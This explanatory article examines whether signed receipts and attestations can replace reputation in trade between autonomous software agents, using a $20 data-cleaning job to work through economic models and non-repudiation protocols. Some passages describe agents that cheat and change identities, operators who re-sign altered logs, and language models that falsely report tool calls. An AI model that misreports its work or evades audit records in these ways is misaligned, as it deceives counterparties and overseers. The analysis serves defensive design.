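# Cryptographic receipts and attestations in place of reputation between autonomous software agents

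## The exchange problem and the terms used

Cryptographic receipts and attestations are signed digital records that let one party show another what happened between them, or what software a machine is running. Researchers and companies have proposed them as a basis for trade between autonomous software agents. Strangers who trade usually rely on reputation as a safeguard, because a seller who cheats loses future customers. This safeguard depends on the seller keeping the same name, but an owner can delete an agent and start an identical copy under a new name at very little cost.

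An agent is software that takes actions, including purchases and sales, without a person approving each one. Its owner is the person or organisation it acts for. Its operator is whoever runs the machine and software on which it executes, which may be the owner or a hosting company. The counterparty is the other side of an exchange. Whether an agent can take part in an exchange depends on its power to transact and has little to do with its intelligence. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, counts a simple script as a possible participant if it can spend from a wallet, but excludes a highly autonomous customer-service bot that cannot create an obligation for anyone.

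### The $20 job

A buyer agent wants someone to remove duplicates, repair dates and fill in missing postcodes in a dataset of 10,000 records. A seller agent offers to do it for $20. Doing the work honestly costs the seller $18 in computing and data lookups, which leaves a profit of $2. The two agents will not trade with each other again.

If the buyer pays first, the seller can do the work and keep $2, or do nothing and keep $20. If the seller works first, the buyer can take the clean file and not pay the $20, which leaves the seller out $18. If both sides see the risk of going first, each waits for the other to begin, and a job that would have left both better off never happens.

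In economics, Greif (2000) argues in *The fundamental problem of exchange* that people enter a beneficial exchange only if they can commit to fulfilling their side of it. Computer scientists met the same problem in electronic trade. *(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design* treats non-delivery as a major problem for transactions between software agents, and analyses exchange with a trusted third party, without one, and with one that steps in only when the exchange fails.

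Splitting the job into batches helps a little. If the seller cleaned 100 records at a time for 20 cents a batch, the buyer would never have more than 20 cents at risk. But one side still has to deliver or pay first on each batch, including the last one, when neither side has anything further to gain from the other. Some work also can't be split, such as finding duplicates, which requires looking at the whole file.

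Tadelis's *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms* models a buyer who must pay first, and whose seller is honest with probability *p* and opportunistic otherwise. The same reasoning applies here. If the clean dataset costs $20 and is worth $25 to the buyer, the buyer gains $5 from an honest seller and loses $20 to a cheat. Paying makes sense only if 5*p* − 20(1 − *p*) is at least zero, so *p* must be at least 0.8. In general, the threshold is the price divided by what the work is worth to the buyer. A buyer who values the same dataset at $50 can expect to break even when only 40 percent of sellers are honest.

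### What reputation does

Reputation affects this calculation in two ways. The buyer learns from it whether the seller is competent and honest, and the seller has a reason not to cheat, because cheating would lose him future business. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008), in *Seller Reputation*, trace these two roles to two gaps in what a buyer knows. One is hidden information, such as whether a consultant has the skill for the job, which past results help clients find out. The other is hidden action, such as how hard the consultant works. An able consultant may slack off when nobody can observe his effort, but the prospect of losing clients restrains him.

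The $20 job has both gaps. The seller's software may be unable to parse the date formats in this file, or it may be able to parse them but skip the work once the money has arrived.

If a seller can show a record of 400 earlier jobs with the results attached, a buyer can revise its estimate of *p* before paying anything. The buyer decides how high that estimate must be. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) makes much the same distinction, defining reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability and trust as the private threshold that a particular client sets for a particular task. A record of easy jobs is weak evidence of how a seller would handle a hard one, and the paper points out that an agent can inflate its history by accepting only simple, low-risk work.

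Proof of cheating disciplines the seller only if it leads to a consequence: other buyers turn the seller away, a third party withholds the payment, the seller forfeits money, or the owner is held responsible for the loss. Suppose the seller takes the $20 and returns the file untouched, and the buyer has flawless proof of this. If nobody else will ever consult the proof, the seller has no money locked up, and no court or platform can reach the owner, then the seller loses nothing.

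Some technical work on trust aims only to inform agents about one another. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014) states that its model is meant to distinguish good agents from bad ones, not directly to make agents behave well. Economists also expect reputation to influence behavior. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) treat reputation as a form of capital, valuable because it attracts future business. In their account, reputation keeps a seller honest, when it does, because the seller fears losing that business.

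Evidence that arrives before the buyer pays can help when cheating is hard to punish, because the buyer can walk away before being cheated. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis observe that a contract promising "you will be paid if you work adequately" would fully solve the problem of hidden effort, and that reputation matters most where such contracts are unavailable or too expensive. Receipts and attestations are appealing largely because people hope they will make such contracts cheap enough for a $20 job.

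### Hashes, signatures, receipts and attestations

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, that serves as the file's fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing one digit in one of the 10,000 records gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same one. If the two sides later dispute which file the buyer sent, anyone with the file and an agreed hash can quickly settle the question, but the hash doesn't show whether the file is any good.

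A public-key signature uses two linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer's software computes the signature from the private key and the message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the message, and the check fails if even one character has changed. A valid signature therefore proves that somebody with access to the private key signed exactly those bytes. It does not prove who that was or that the message is true. For example, a seller that cleaned no records can still validly sign the message "I cleaned all 10,000 records".

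A receipt is a digitally signed statement that an event took place. For the $20 job, it might contain a job number, the hash of the raw file, the hash of the returned file, the time of delivery and a signature over all of these. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a similar receipt for an agent's calls to outside tools, such as an email search. That design uses an HMAC, a code made and checked with the same secret key. The software around the language model holds the key and the model does not, so the model cannot fabricate a receipt for a search that never ran. This works well inside one system but fails between strangers, because a buyer who has the key to check a receipt can also forge one. Trade needs public-key signatures, such as the Ed25519 signatures that *CATP* (2026) uses in its receipts for decisions about what an agent may do.

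An attestation is signed evidence about the state of a system, especially which code it runs. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe a fuller version, a certificate that a given program produced a given output from a given input. In the example, it would show that a particular cleaning program produced the clean file from the buyer's own data. Some processors can supply evidence about their code to a distant party, which is called remote attestation. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, use "attestation" more loosely, both for this kind of evidence and for certificates in which an authority vouches for an agent's identity or skill. "Credential" is a clearer name for these certificates, because an authority's good opinion of an agent is not evidence of what code the agent is running now.

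### Five questions to ask of any evidence

A genuine record can still leave the buyer no safer. It helps to ask five questions about it: who acted, what happened, whether anything is missing, whether the work was good, and what happens if it was not. Gong has a comparable list of what must be known in financial markets: who authorised an action, what mandate constrained it, which counterparty the agent selected, whether the service was delivered, and how to reconstruct the action afterwards. A mandate is a signed statement of what an owner has authorised an agent to do.

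A signature shows which key was used but not who controls it, and the key may be only an hour old. Gatta and colleagues distinguish protocol identity, the identifier that a system records, from economic identity, the person or firm that would bear the consequences. They find that ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard for registering agents, provides only protocol identity on its blockchain. Even a well-established identity doesn't show that an agent behaves well. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that the certificates behind secure websites authenticate domains, not conduct. One party may also control a hundred keys, present them as independent traders, known as Sybil identities, and use them to endorse one another.

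A receipt is strongest as evidence of what happened, but its reliability depends on whoever signed it. *CATP* acknowledges that its receipt cannot independently prove that the machine that issued it was honest. Facts from outside the system pose a further problem. In an example from Allen and colleagues, a trusted computer can show that a report of rain in New York came from a particular website, but not that it is raining there. Similarly, a seller might prove that it took its postcodes from a named directory, but the directory could be ten years out of date.

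A set of records is **complete** if it omits nothing relevant. Signing each record doesn't show that the set is complete. A seller who satisfied 40 buyers and cheated 60 can present only the 40 favorable receipts, all of them valid. Hu and Rong call this partial logging and list it among the weaknesses of cryptographic proof. Records can also be missing because they were never created. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that receipts be signed by the services an agent calls rather than by the agent, but an agent that avoids those services leaves no receipts. Transparency logs, which are public append-only records designed to make later changes detectable, address part of the problem.

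The hash of the returned file identifies what the seller delivered, but it doesn't show whether the work was good. If the seller was asked to remove duplicates and deleted every third record instead, the hash would be just as valid. Even the certificate that Allen and colleagues describe shows only that a program ran faithfully, and a bad cleaning program can run faithfully too. Hu and Rong similarly note that an agent can correctly prove that it carried out a harmful policy. An evaluator therefore has to compare the file with what the buyer asked for and decide whether the work meets the condition for payment. The evaluator may be the buyer, a third party or another program.

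The parties can prepare for a breach by arranging an escrow, in which a third party or a program holds the $20 until the evaluator approves the work. The seller can also lock up a deposit in advance, which it forfeits if a breach is proven. A court can pursue the agent's owner if anyone can find them. Otherwise, the penalty is lost business, which does little to deter an agent with a disposable identity, meaning a name or key that it can easily abandon and replace. Returning under a new identity to escape a bad record is called whitewashing. Public blockchains make every transaction visible, but Gatta and colleagues observe that this transparency does not by itself make anyone accountable.

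### Six grounds for trusting an agent

Records are only one way to deal with the exchange problem. Hu and Rong compared the protocols companies and developers had proposed for dealings between agents and sorted the grounds for trust into six kinds. The table shows how each kind applies to the $20 job and lists the main weaknesses Hu and Rong identify.

| Ground for trust | In the $20 job | Main weaknesses |
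|---|---|---|
| Brief | A certifying body has signed a credential for the seller's data-cleaning skills | Only as good as the issuer; may lag behind the seller's current behaviour |
| Claim | The seller describes its own skills in a public profile | Nobody has verified it |
| Proof | A receipt or attestation shows what the seller did or which program it ran | Costly; the parties must be able to specify the task precisely; secure hardware has its own flaws |
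| Stake | The seller locks up a deposit that it forfeits for cheating | Someone must detect the cheating; a large enough gain outweighs the deposit |
| Reputation | Earlier buyers have rated the seller | Collusion, Sybil identities, false reports; newcomers have no record |
| Constraint | The seller's program runs in a sealed environment and cannot copy the records elsewhere | Limits useful work as well as harm; programs sometimes escape |

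Hu and Rong conclude that no single ground is enough. They would require proof and stake for actions that could do serious damage, use credentials for identity and for finding partners, and treat reputation as a supplementary signal. They reached this judgement by reading designs and did not measure fraud or losses in a working market. The categories also overlap. A credential is itself a signed document, and a rating system that accepts only ratings with receipts attached is partly proof and partly reputation. Escrow is probably the first safeguard two wary strangers would think of, but it has no row of its own.

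Of the six, briefs, claims and proofs fill one of reputation's two roles, informing the buyer. A stake mainly fills the other, disciplining the seller, though a seller's willingness to post a large one also gives the buyer some information. Constraint does neither, and Hu and Rong call it a substitute for trust rather than a measure of it. The sealed environment keeps the seller from stealing the records but doesn't affect whether the seller repairs the dates. Reputation informs and disciplines through the same history, so it stops doing both when the seller changes its name.

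## How reputation disciplines a seller, and when disposable identities undo it

Reputation keeps a seller honest when it would lose more in future business than it would gain by cheating. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) derives this condition for a market where no court or other third party enforces promises. In the model, buyers cannot judge quality before they pay, but they freely share information with one another, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them from the next period on. If competition has pushed the price down until it just covers costs, however, an honest firm makes no profit and so loses none when its customers leave. The firm keeps its promises only if it earns a continuing profit whose present value is greater than the one-time gain from cheating.

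Suppose the seller in the $20 job expects a steady supply of such jobs, each from a different buyer. It makes $2 on each job it does honestly, and would make $18 more by cheating on one. Suppose also that its discount factor is 0.95, so a dollar from the next job counts as 95 cents today. The discount may reflect delay, or a 5 percent chance after each job that the business ends. The next job is then worth $1.90 to the seller, the one after it about $1.81, and all future jobs together 2 × 0.95/0.05, or $38. If cheating would lose the seller all of this business, it would give up $38 to gain $18, so it does the work.

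This margin is sensitive to the discount factor. At 0.9, future profit is worth exactly $18, and the seller has no reason to prefer honesty. The margin also depends on how likely other buyers are to find out about the cheating. At a discount factor of 0.95, the seller stays honest only if that chance is at least 18/38, or about 47 percent.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, likewise finds that good products must sell at a premium above their cost, which keeps sellers from cutting quality and repays them for building a reputation. Shapiro's 1980 working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, gives the size of the premium. If good work costs *c*, the worst work a seller can get away with costs *c*₀, and the interest rate per period is *r*, the price must be at least *c* + *r*(*c* − *c*₀). In the $20 job, *c* is $18,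 *c*₀ is zero and *r* is about 5.3 percent (a discount factor of 0.95). The lowest price that keeps the seller honest is therefore $18.95, so $20 is high enough.

The premium rises if buyers take longer to notice bad work. Under Shapiro's formula for delayed detection, the lowest safe price is $19.94 if buyers discover fraud after two jobs and $21 if they discover it after three. At $20, the seller would cheat if it expected to complete three jobs before anybody noticed. Receipts could lower the price an honest seller has to charge just by getting evidence to other buyers sooner.

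MacLeod surveys the literature on contracts that courts cannot fully enforce and finds that paying a premium, with the prospect of repeat purchases, is generally not the most efficient way to get good work, and that performance pay can often increase total output.

Klein and Leffler's condition rests on the assumptions that every buyer hears about a cheat and, as a footnote in their paper specifies, that a firm which has lost its customers cannot start again in the same industry under a new name. Both are hard to meet in a market of software agents.

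### How strangers punish a cheat

Two agents that will never meet again cannot punish each other, but other agents can punish a cheater on the victim's behalf. The economist Michihiro Kandori analysed this in 1992 and called it community enforcement. In the most extreme version, traders meet at random and do not know one another's names. Each trader cooperates until somebody cheats it, then cheats everyone it meets. Its victims do the same, so a single act of cheating spreads through the population until cooperation collapses. A trader that understands this has a reason not to cheat first, because it will need the market later.

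A new name doesn't help a cheat here, since nobody was using names in the first place. But the punishment is slow, because the number of cheats can at most double in each round. In a market of 1,000 agents, the breakdown takes at least ten rounds to reach everyone. The punishment also falls mostly on innocent agents, and a mistake can trigger it as easily as fraud. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) reports earlier results that anonymous traders can sustain full cooperation if errors become vanishingly rare in a population of a given size, but that no cooperation survives if the error rate is small but fixed and the population grows large.

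Punishing only the guilty requires some record of who they are. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) studied how a medieval trading community might have kept one through the law merchant. Masten and Prufer (2014), following the usual account, describe the law merchant as a body of customary trading rules administered by private judges chosen for their knowledge of commerce. Keeping every trader in a large community informed about every other would have been too expensive. Milgrom and colleagues argue that a system of judges could make reputation work with far less information by encouraging merchants to do five things that might each require some sacrifice: behave honestly, punish violators, check how others had behaved, give evidence against cheats, and pay any judgments against themselves.

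This kind of record keeper could serve the $20 job. Before hiring the seller, the buyer asks it whether the seller has any unpaid judgments. If the seller then takes the $20 and returns the file untouched, the buyer presents the evidence and the record keeper orders the seller to repay the $20. A seller that refuses goes on the list, and later buyers who ask about it turn it away. Being on the list would cost the seller $38 in future profit, so it repays the $20. Cheating gained the seller $18 but cost it $20, so it would have done better to clean the file.

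A buyer complains to get its money back. The record keeper can give buyers a reason to ask about a seller before trading by refusing to hear complaints from those who did not. Each buyer needs only one answer about one seller, so nobody has to know the seller's whole history. Signed receipts could make the evidence easy to produce and hard to dispute.

This works even though the buyer and the seller never meet again, because the seller's later buyers can consult the same list. Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, a review of the paper, gives the example of a merchant who supplies inferior goods and then skips town, leaving his victim with little recourse. The local authorities can no longer reach him, but traders in the next town can still consult his record, provided he trades under the same identity.

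Historians dispute whether anything like this happened. Kadens calls the story a myth in *The Medieval Law Merchant*. After examining the evidence on medieval trade, she suggests that there was little room for a specialised merchants' law and that merchants had little need of one. Her objection weakens the law merchant as a precedent, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic of the record keeper, which depends only on the incentives of traders who keep their names.

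An agent's owner can escape a bad record by restarting the seller under another name. When the next buyer asks about the new name, the record keeper correctly reports nothing against it. The owner will pay a $20 judgment against the seller only if a new name would cost more than $20.

### What a new name has to cost

If buyers treat newcomers as well as established sellers, a seller loses nothing by changing its name. It can cheat, gain $18, return under a new name and cheat again. This whitewashing stops being profitable only if newcomers do worse than sellers with a record. Suppose newcomers make no profit on their first *T* jobs. A seller that cheats and restarts then loses the profit on *T* jobs instead of on all future jobs, a loss of 38(1 − 0.95^*T*) dollars. The loss is $17.47 for *T* = 12, slightly less than the gain from cheating, and $18.49 for *T* = 13. The seller is therefore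 better off honest only if a new name means at least 13 jobs without profit.

Making the seller more patient doesn't help much. With a discount factor of 0.99, the seller's future profit is worth $198, but a seller that cheats can keep most of it by restarting under a new identity, and newcomers must still work 10 jobs without profit.

The 13-job figure also assumes that newcomers cannot steal during those jobs. If buyers pay the $18 costs in advance, a newcomer can keep the money and vanish, and its owner can repeat this on every job for nine times the honest profit. Shapiro's model avoids this problem by requiring new firms to sell at the price of the worst permissible product. Otherwise an entrant could sell shoddy goods for one period at more than they cost and leave. In the $20 job, the worst product is an untouched file, which is worth nothing, so the newcomer would have to do its first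 job for free. It would lose $20, made up of the $18 it spends on the work and the $2 profit it forgoes. To a seller deciding now whether to cheat, that loss on its next job is worth $19, which is enough to deter it. A single free job therefore deters cheating about as well as 13 jobs at cost. Buyers could also pay newcomers only after delivery, but the newcomer would then risk the buyer keeping both the file and the money.

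An honest newcomer also has to work through the 13 jobs without profit, because buyers cannot tell it apart from a cheat with a new name. It could otherwise have expected $40 in profit over its whole future, with profits after the first job discounted. The 13 jobs reduce that by $19.47.

Friedman and Resnick asked whether a community could avoid penalizing honest newcomers in this way. In their model, players from a large population meet in random pairs. Two players who cooperate get 1 each, and two who defect get nothing. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator gets −1. After each round, some players leave and the same number of new ones arrive. Everybody can see the full history attached to every name, which is more than any system of receipts could provide, but any player can take a new name for free.

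If names are permanent, players can sustain nearly full cooperation by cooperating with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous round. This stops working once players can change names, because a player can defect and return as a newcomer with whom others will cooperate. The whole community could instead stop cooperating forever after the first defection. That deters everyone, even if they can change names, but a single mistake would end cooperation permanently.

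The convention Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues" works even when players make mistakes and can change their names. When an established player meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the established player defects often enough to make new names unattractive. Players with good records cooperate with each other, and anyone who breaks the rules is treated as a newcomer again. Friedman and Resnick found milder versions in real trading communities. New sellers on eBay might have to accept lower prices, and people trading cards for the game *Magic* online expected whichever party lacked a reputation to send its card first.

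Under the convention, the community loses a share α/(2 − α) of what full cooperation would produce, where α is the fraction of players replaced each round. The loss is about 5 percent if players last ten rounds on average and about 14 percent if they last only four. Frequent turnover among honest agents therefore increases the loss that disposable identities cause for everyone.

Friedman and Resnick also proved that no other equilibrium does significantly better when the population is large and mistakes are rare. They first showed that established players must expect to earn enough more than newcomers, on average, to make keeping their names worthwhile. They then showed that the least wasteful way to create this gap is to transfer payoff from newcomers to established players, which happens when established players defect against newcomers.

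More lenient conventions gain very little. Suppose a community charged newcomers dues only if somebody had misbehaved in the previous round. With 10,000 agents that each make a mistake one time in a thousand, only about one round in 22,000 would be free of mistakes, so the community would be charging newcomers almost all the time.

The same reasoning favours a free first job over a long period without work. When the newcomer works for free, the buyer gains what the newcomer gives up. If buyers instead refuse to hire the newcomer for 13 jobs, the two sides together lose $7 on each job, the difference between the $25 a buyer thinks the clean dataset is worth and what it costs to clean the data. Friedman and Resnick similarly conclude that starting newcomers on low-stakes exchanges wastes more than making them pay established players.

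An entry fee makes the dues explicit, and because it only transfers money, it need not waste anything. For the $20 job, the fee would have to be about $19. A newcomer that expected to do fewer than 13 jobs could not earn that back, so it would stay out even if it was honest. A fee high enough to deter wealthy cheats also excludes poorer participants.

Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. A trusted intermediary gives each person at most one for each community. The identifier hides its holder's identity, but everyone knows that the holder cannot get another. Players may still use ordinary names, but others defect against those who do, so anyone who wants to cooperate chooses the permanent identifier.

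Cryptography can keep the intermediary from learning which name belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick compare the method to signing an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant writes the new name on a sheet of paper, seals it in the envelope and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this applicant has not applied before, then signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon copies its signature onto the sheet inside. The applicant can then take out the sheet and show other players a certified name that the intermediary has never seen.

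The scheme restores nearly full cooperation in the model, but it relies on each applicant already having a key tied to a permanent, true identity, so that the intermediary can recognise a second application. A software agent has no such identity of its own. If an owner can create a thousand agents and have each of them apply, the limit doesn't work, so the intermediary would have to limit applications per owner instead.

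### When a good reputation makes cheating more tempting

So far, every job has been worth $20. In practice, a seller with a better record attracts more and larger jobs, so it has more to steal. Gatta and colleagues model this by describing an agent's reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1. The reputation level, *F*, measures how good its ratings are, and the maturity, *M*, measures how much recent evidence supports them. An agent with five perfect ratings has a high level and low maturity.

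Level and maturity together determine *v*, the volume of business that customers entrust to the agent in each period. They reinforce each other, and if either is zero, the agent attracts no business. In the paper's numerical work, *v* is the square root of *F* × *M*.

In each period the agent either continues honestly or cheats. If it continues, it earns a fee *f* on every dollar of volume and chooses how much effort, *q*, to make. Effort costs money but improves the agent's future ratings. If it cheats, it takes a share θ of the volume, pays κ to get back into business, and starts the next period with a damaged reputation or a new name.

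The agent compares the total value of the two choices, including everything that follows from them. Gatta and colleagues call the difference the temptation function. Without deposits, which the full model also includes, it is

Δ = (θ − f)v − κ + βV(after cheating) − max over q of [βV(after honest work) − c(q)]

where β is the discount factor, *V* is the value of all future profit from a given reputation, and *c*(*q*) is the cost of effort. The first term is the immediate gain from stealing instead of collecting the fee. The agent then subtracts the cost of returning, adds what its future is worth after cheating, and subtracts what its future would have been worth if it had stayed honest and chosen the best level of effort. When Δ is positive, the agent cheats.

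A better reputation raises the first term, because there is more to steal, and the last, because there is more future business to lose. Either can grow faster. Gatta and colleagues show that, in the limiting case where each new job barely changes the agent's reputation, temptation rises with reputation if θ is greater than *f*/(1 − β), the value of collecting the fee on one dollar of volume in every period from now on. Extra business therefore makes an agent less trustworthy if it can steal more from each dollar today than it could ever earn on it honestly.

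The table applies the paper's limiting formula to its baseline values, with the largest possible volume scaled to $100. An honest agent earns 6 cents on each dollar, and a cheat takes 70 cents. Getting back into business costs $5, and an agent with a new name attracts $1 of volume per period.

| Volume per period | Staying honest, β = 0.9 | Stealing and restarting, β = 0.9 | Staying honest, β = 0.95 | Stealing and restarting, β = 0.95 |
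|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $12.00 | $9.54 | $24.00 | $10.14 |
| $40 | $24.00 | $23.54 | $48.00 | $24.14 |
| $60 | $36.00 | $37.54 | $72.00 | $38.14 |
| $100 | $60.00 | $65.54 | $120.00 | $66.14 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent is honest while it is small and cheats once it handles more than about $45 per period. The $5 cost of returning is a serious obstacle to a small thief but not to a large one. A buyer who looked only at the agent's record would see it improving right up to the theft. With a discount factor of 0.95, the agent stays honest at every size and has more to lose as it grows. The agent's behavior switches between these two patterns at a discount factor of about 0.914. These figures leave out the cost of doing good work because effort has no effect on reputation in the limiting case. In practice, that cost would make honesty somewhat less attractive.

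This discipline also depends heavily on a fresh start being worth little. The model gives a new agent 1 percent of the largest possible volume, which already imposes heavy dues on newcomers. If newcomers attracted $20 per period instead of $1, a cheat could steal $14, pay $5 to return and repeat this every period. At a discount factor of 0.95, an agent with $100 of volume would then make $236 by stealing and restarting but $120 by staying honest, so treating newcomers generously would undo the discipline that the table shows at 0.95.

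Gatta and colleagues then solved the full model by computer on a grid of 300 reputation levels by 300 maturity levels, and measured the share of reputational states in which the agent would cheat. That share was smaller when the discount factor was higher. It was also generally smaller when an agent that cheated had to start again under a new name than when it could carry on under its old one.

That second result depends on how little a theft damages the old name, so it doesn't contradict the rest of this section. If the agent keeps its old name, the theft counts as one more bad rating, and the agent keeps the maturity of its record. If each period's rating has a weight of 10 percent, a single theft lowers a perfect level only from 1 to 0.9. A rating system that averages a theft in with hundreds of satisfactory jobs therefore gives the agent little reason to change its name. The model fixes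 in advance whether the agent keeps or changes its name after a theft. A real cheat could pick whichever suited it better, so it would be at least as tempted to steal as in either case.

The computer solutions also test how far the simple rule holds. When reputation moves each period by 0.1 percent of the gap between its old value and the new evidence, the boundary between honesty and cheating almost matches the formula's. Gatta and colleagues repeated the calculation with rates of 1, 10 and 20 percent. The boundary moved steadily away from the formula's, and temptation no longer always rose with reputation. The table is therefore a fair guide for agents whose reputations change slowly, but a poor one for agents that can gain or lose a reputation in a few jobs.

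In the model, even an agent that never cheats puts in less effort as its reputation rises, because each further improvement in its score brings in less extra business. It puts in more effort as its record grows longer, because customers respond more to a good score backed by a long history. High ratings on a short record are therefore a poor sign of how hard the agent will work next, apart from any risk of theft.

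These results come from a model that uses no field data. Gatta and colleagues chose the fee, the share an agent can steal and the cost of returning, and they leave the comparison with real agent markets to future work. The model replaces random variation in individual ratings with averages, treats all customers alike and leaves out fake feedback. At the paper's baseline values, whether a growing reputation makes an agent safer or more dangerous depends on whether the agent's discount factor is above or below about 0.914. The paper does not estimate the discount factor of any real agent.

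## Who signs a receipt and what the signature proves

Other buyers can avoid a seller that cheats only if they hear about the cheating and believe the evidence. In the $20 job, the evidence might be a record signed by the seller, by the company that hosts the seller, by a postcode directory the seller consulted, or by the buyer and seller together. All four cases use the same signature mathematics, but they differ in who could have signed something false and why that party might want to.

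### Non-repudiation protocols

In the 1990s, computer scientists designed non-repudiation protocols, which leave each side of an electronic exchange with evidence that the other took part. Kremer, Markowitch and Zhou (2002), in *An Intensive Survey of Fair Non-repudiation Protocols*, distinguish two kinds of evidence. The recipient of a message keeps evidence of origin, in case the sender denies sending it. The sender keeps evidence of receipt, in case the recipient denies getting it. According to Zhou and Gollmann (1997), in *Evidence and non-repudiation*, the ultimate purpose of non-repudiation is to settle disputes about whether a claimed event happened.

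If the seller simply sends the file and the buyer sends back a receipt, the exchange is unfair to the seller, because the buyer can look at the file before deciding whether to acknowledge it. *Observations on non-repudiation* (1996) calls this the selective receipt problem. Zhou and Gollmann's *A fair non-repudiation protocol* (1996) addresses it with a trusted third party that does as little as possible.

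In the $20 job, their protocol would have the seller encrypt the clean file with a fresh key and send the buyer the encrypted file with a signature over it. The buyer cannot open the file yet, but signs and returns a receipt for it. The seller then gives the key to the third party, which never handles the file. The third party publishes the key in a public directory with its own signed confirmation. The buyer collects the key and opens the file, and the seller collects the confirmation to complete its evidence.

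If the buyer later denies receiving the file, the seller shows a judge the clean file, the encrypted file, the key, the buyer's receipt and the third party's confirmation. The judge checks both signatures and checks that the key turns the encrypted file into the clean one. The buyer's receipt alone would not be enough, because the buyer might have received the encrypted file but not the key.

The seller still has an advantage because it alone decides when to release the key. It can wait until the buyer gives up and deletes the encrypted file, then submit the key and have complete evidence that the buyer received a file the buyer can no longer open. A deadline for the key helps, but Kim, Park and Baek, in *Improving Fairness and Privacy of Zhou-Gollmann's Fair Non-repudiation Protocol*, found that the seller can submit the key just before the deadline and disrupt the buyer's network connection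 until the third party removes the key. In their remedy, the buyer writes an earlier deadline into its receipt to leave itself time to collect the key, which requires all three parties' clocks to agree.

Kim and colleagues also point out that anyone who intercepts the encrypted file can read it once the key is public. To prevent this, they instead publish a value from which only the buyer can compute the key. Another variant, in Zhou and Gollmann's *Efficient non-repudiation protocol* (1997), involves the third party only when one side fails to get its evidence.

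The buyer in this protocol signs before it can read the file, so its receipt cannot be evidence that the work was good. The seller's signature is more useful, because if the seller returned the file untouched, the buyer can use the signature to prove exactly what the seller sent. But if a judge cannot find the seller's owner, there is still nobody the judge can order to repay the $20.

### Four possible signers

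Designers of receipts for software agents have proposed four kinds of signer.

| Signer | Example from the $20 job | Who could lie | What a stranger may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent or its runtime | The seller signs that it repaired all the dates | The seller, its owner or its operator | Whoever holds the key made this claim and cannot easily disown it |
| A proxy run by the operator | The hosting company's software signs that it let the seller call a postcode directory | The operator, which may also be the owner | The operator vouches for the record |
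| The service that received the call | The directory signs that it answered the seller's lookup | The service, alone or with the seller's owner | Somebody outside the seller's machine saw the call, if the service is independent |
| Both sides jointly | Buyer and seller sign the same record of delivery | The two together, or one owner who holds both keys | Both keyholders accepted the same record |

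Several of these designs are drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. *Proof-of-Behavior Protocol for Autonomous AI Agents* (Dembowski, 2026) proposes AgentLedger, a design that uses the agent's own key to sign receipts. A program called a policy gate checks each action against the agent's rules before the action runs. If the gate refuses, the software signs and stores a "denied" receipt before blocking the action. If the gate allows the action, the software signs a receipt after the action finishes or fails.

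Dembowski wants to prevent the agent and its operator from changing a record undetected, but acknowledges in the draft's security section that anyone who holds the signing key and can write to the file can rebuild the entire history and sign it again. Only someone who had saved part of the earlier history elsewhere would notice. The agent's identity is just its public key, and the software creates a new key for each copy of the agent unless the operator keeps the old one, so an operator can discard the signer's identity as easily as the agent.

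A seller's signature is still useful when the statement goes against the seller's interest. "I have been paid $20 and owe a clean file by noon" helps the buyer because a seller would have little reason to sign it falsely. Signing "I repaired all the dates" barely makes the claim more credible, since the seller benefits if the buyer believes it.

### Receipts that catch an agent's mistakes

An agent's language model may also mistakenly report work the agent never did. Basu's *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* addresses this with receipts from the runtime, the software that carries out the model's tool calls. For an email search, the receipt records the tool's name, hashes of the request and the result, the number of emails found, and selected facts such as the senders' names.

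The model then writes its answer and labels each claim by its source, such as direct tool output, an inference, or an outside website. A checking program compares the claims with the receipts. If a receipt records three emails and the model reports five, the program flags the answer. Claude supplied the labels about 92 percent of the time and open-weight models about 85 percent. Without labels, the program can still catch wrong counts, but it has more trouble telling inferences from observations.

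Basu tested the system on 1,800 simulated answers in four languages. Of these, 1,200 contained a deliberately inserted error and 600 were correct.

| Inserted error | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| False claim that a search found nothing | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact from a tool's output | 89.1% |
| Wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
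| Source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91 percent, but the rates for the six kinds of error average 87 percent. The two figures should match, because each kind of error appears 200 times. The system wrongly flagged 4 percent of correct answers and added about 12 milliseconds to each response. The best alternative in the comparison, a classifier trained on features of the response, caught 68 percent of errors and wrongly flagged 10 percent of correct answers. Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler than inserted ones.

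In the formula Basu gives, the signature covers the tool's name, the two hashes and the time, but not the number of results or the extracted facts. Somebody with access to the stored receipts could therefore change those two fields, which the checking program relies on, without invalidating the signature.

For the $20 job, such a system would help an honest owner whose model falsely reports looking up postcodes. It gives the buyer little protection against a dishonest owner. Figuera's *Notarized Agents* objects that the operator controls the runtime, so the runtime's receipts cannot expose the operator. Even with public-key signatures, the operator could sign false receipts.

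### Receipts signed by the operator's proxy

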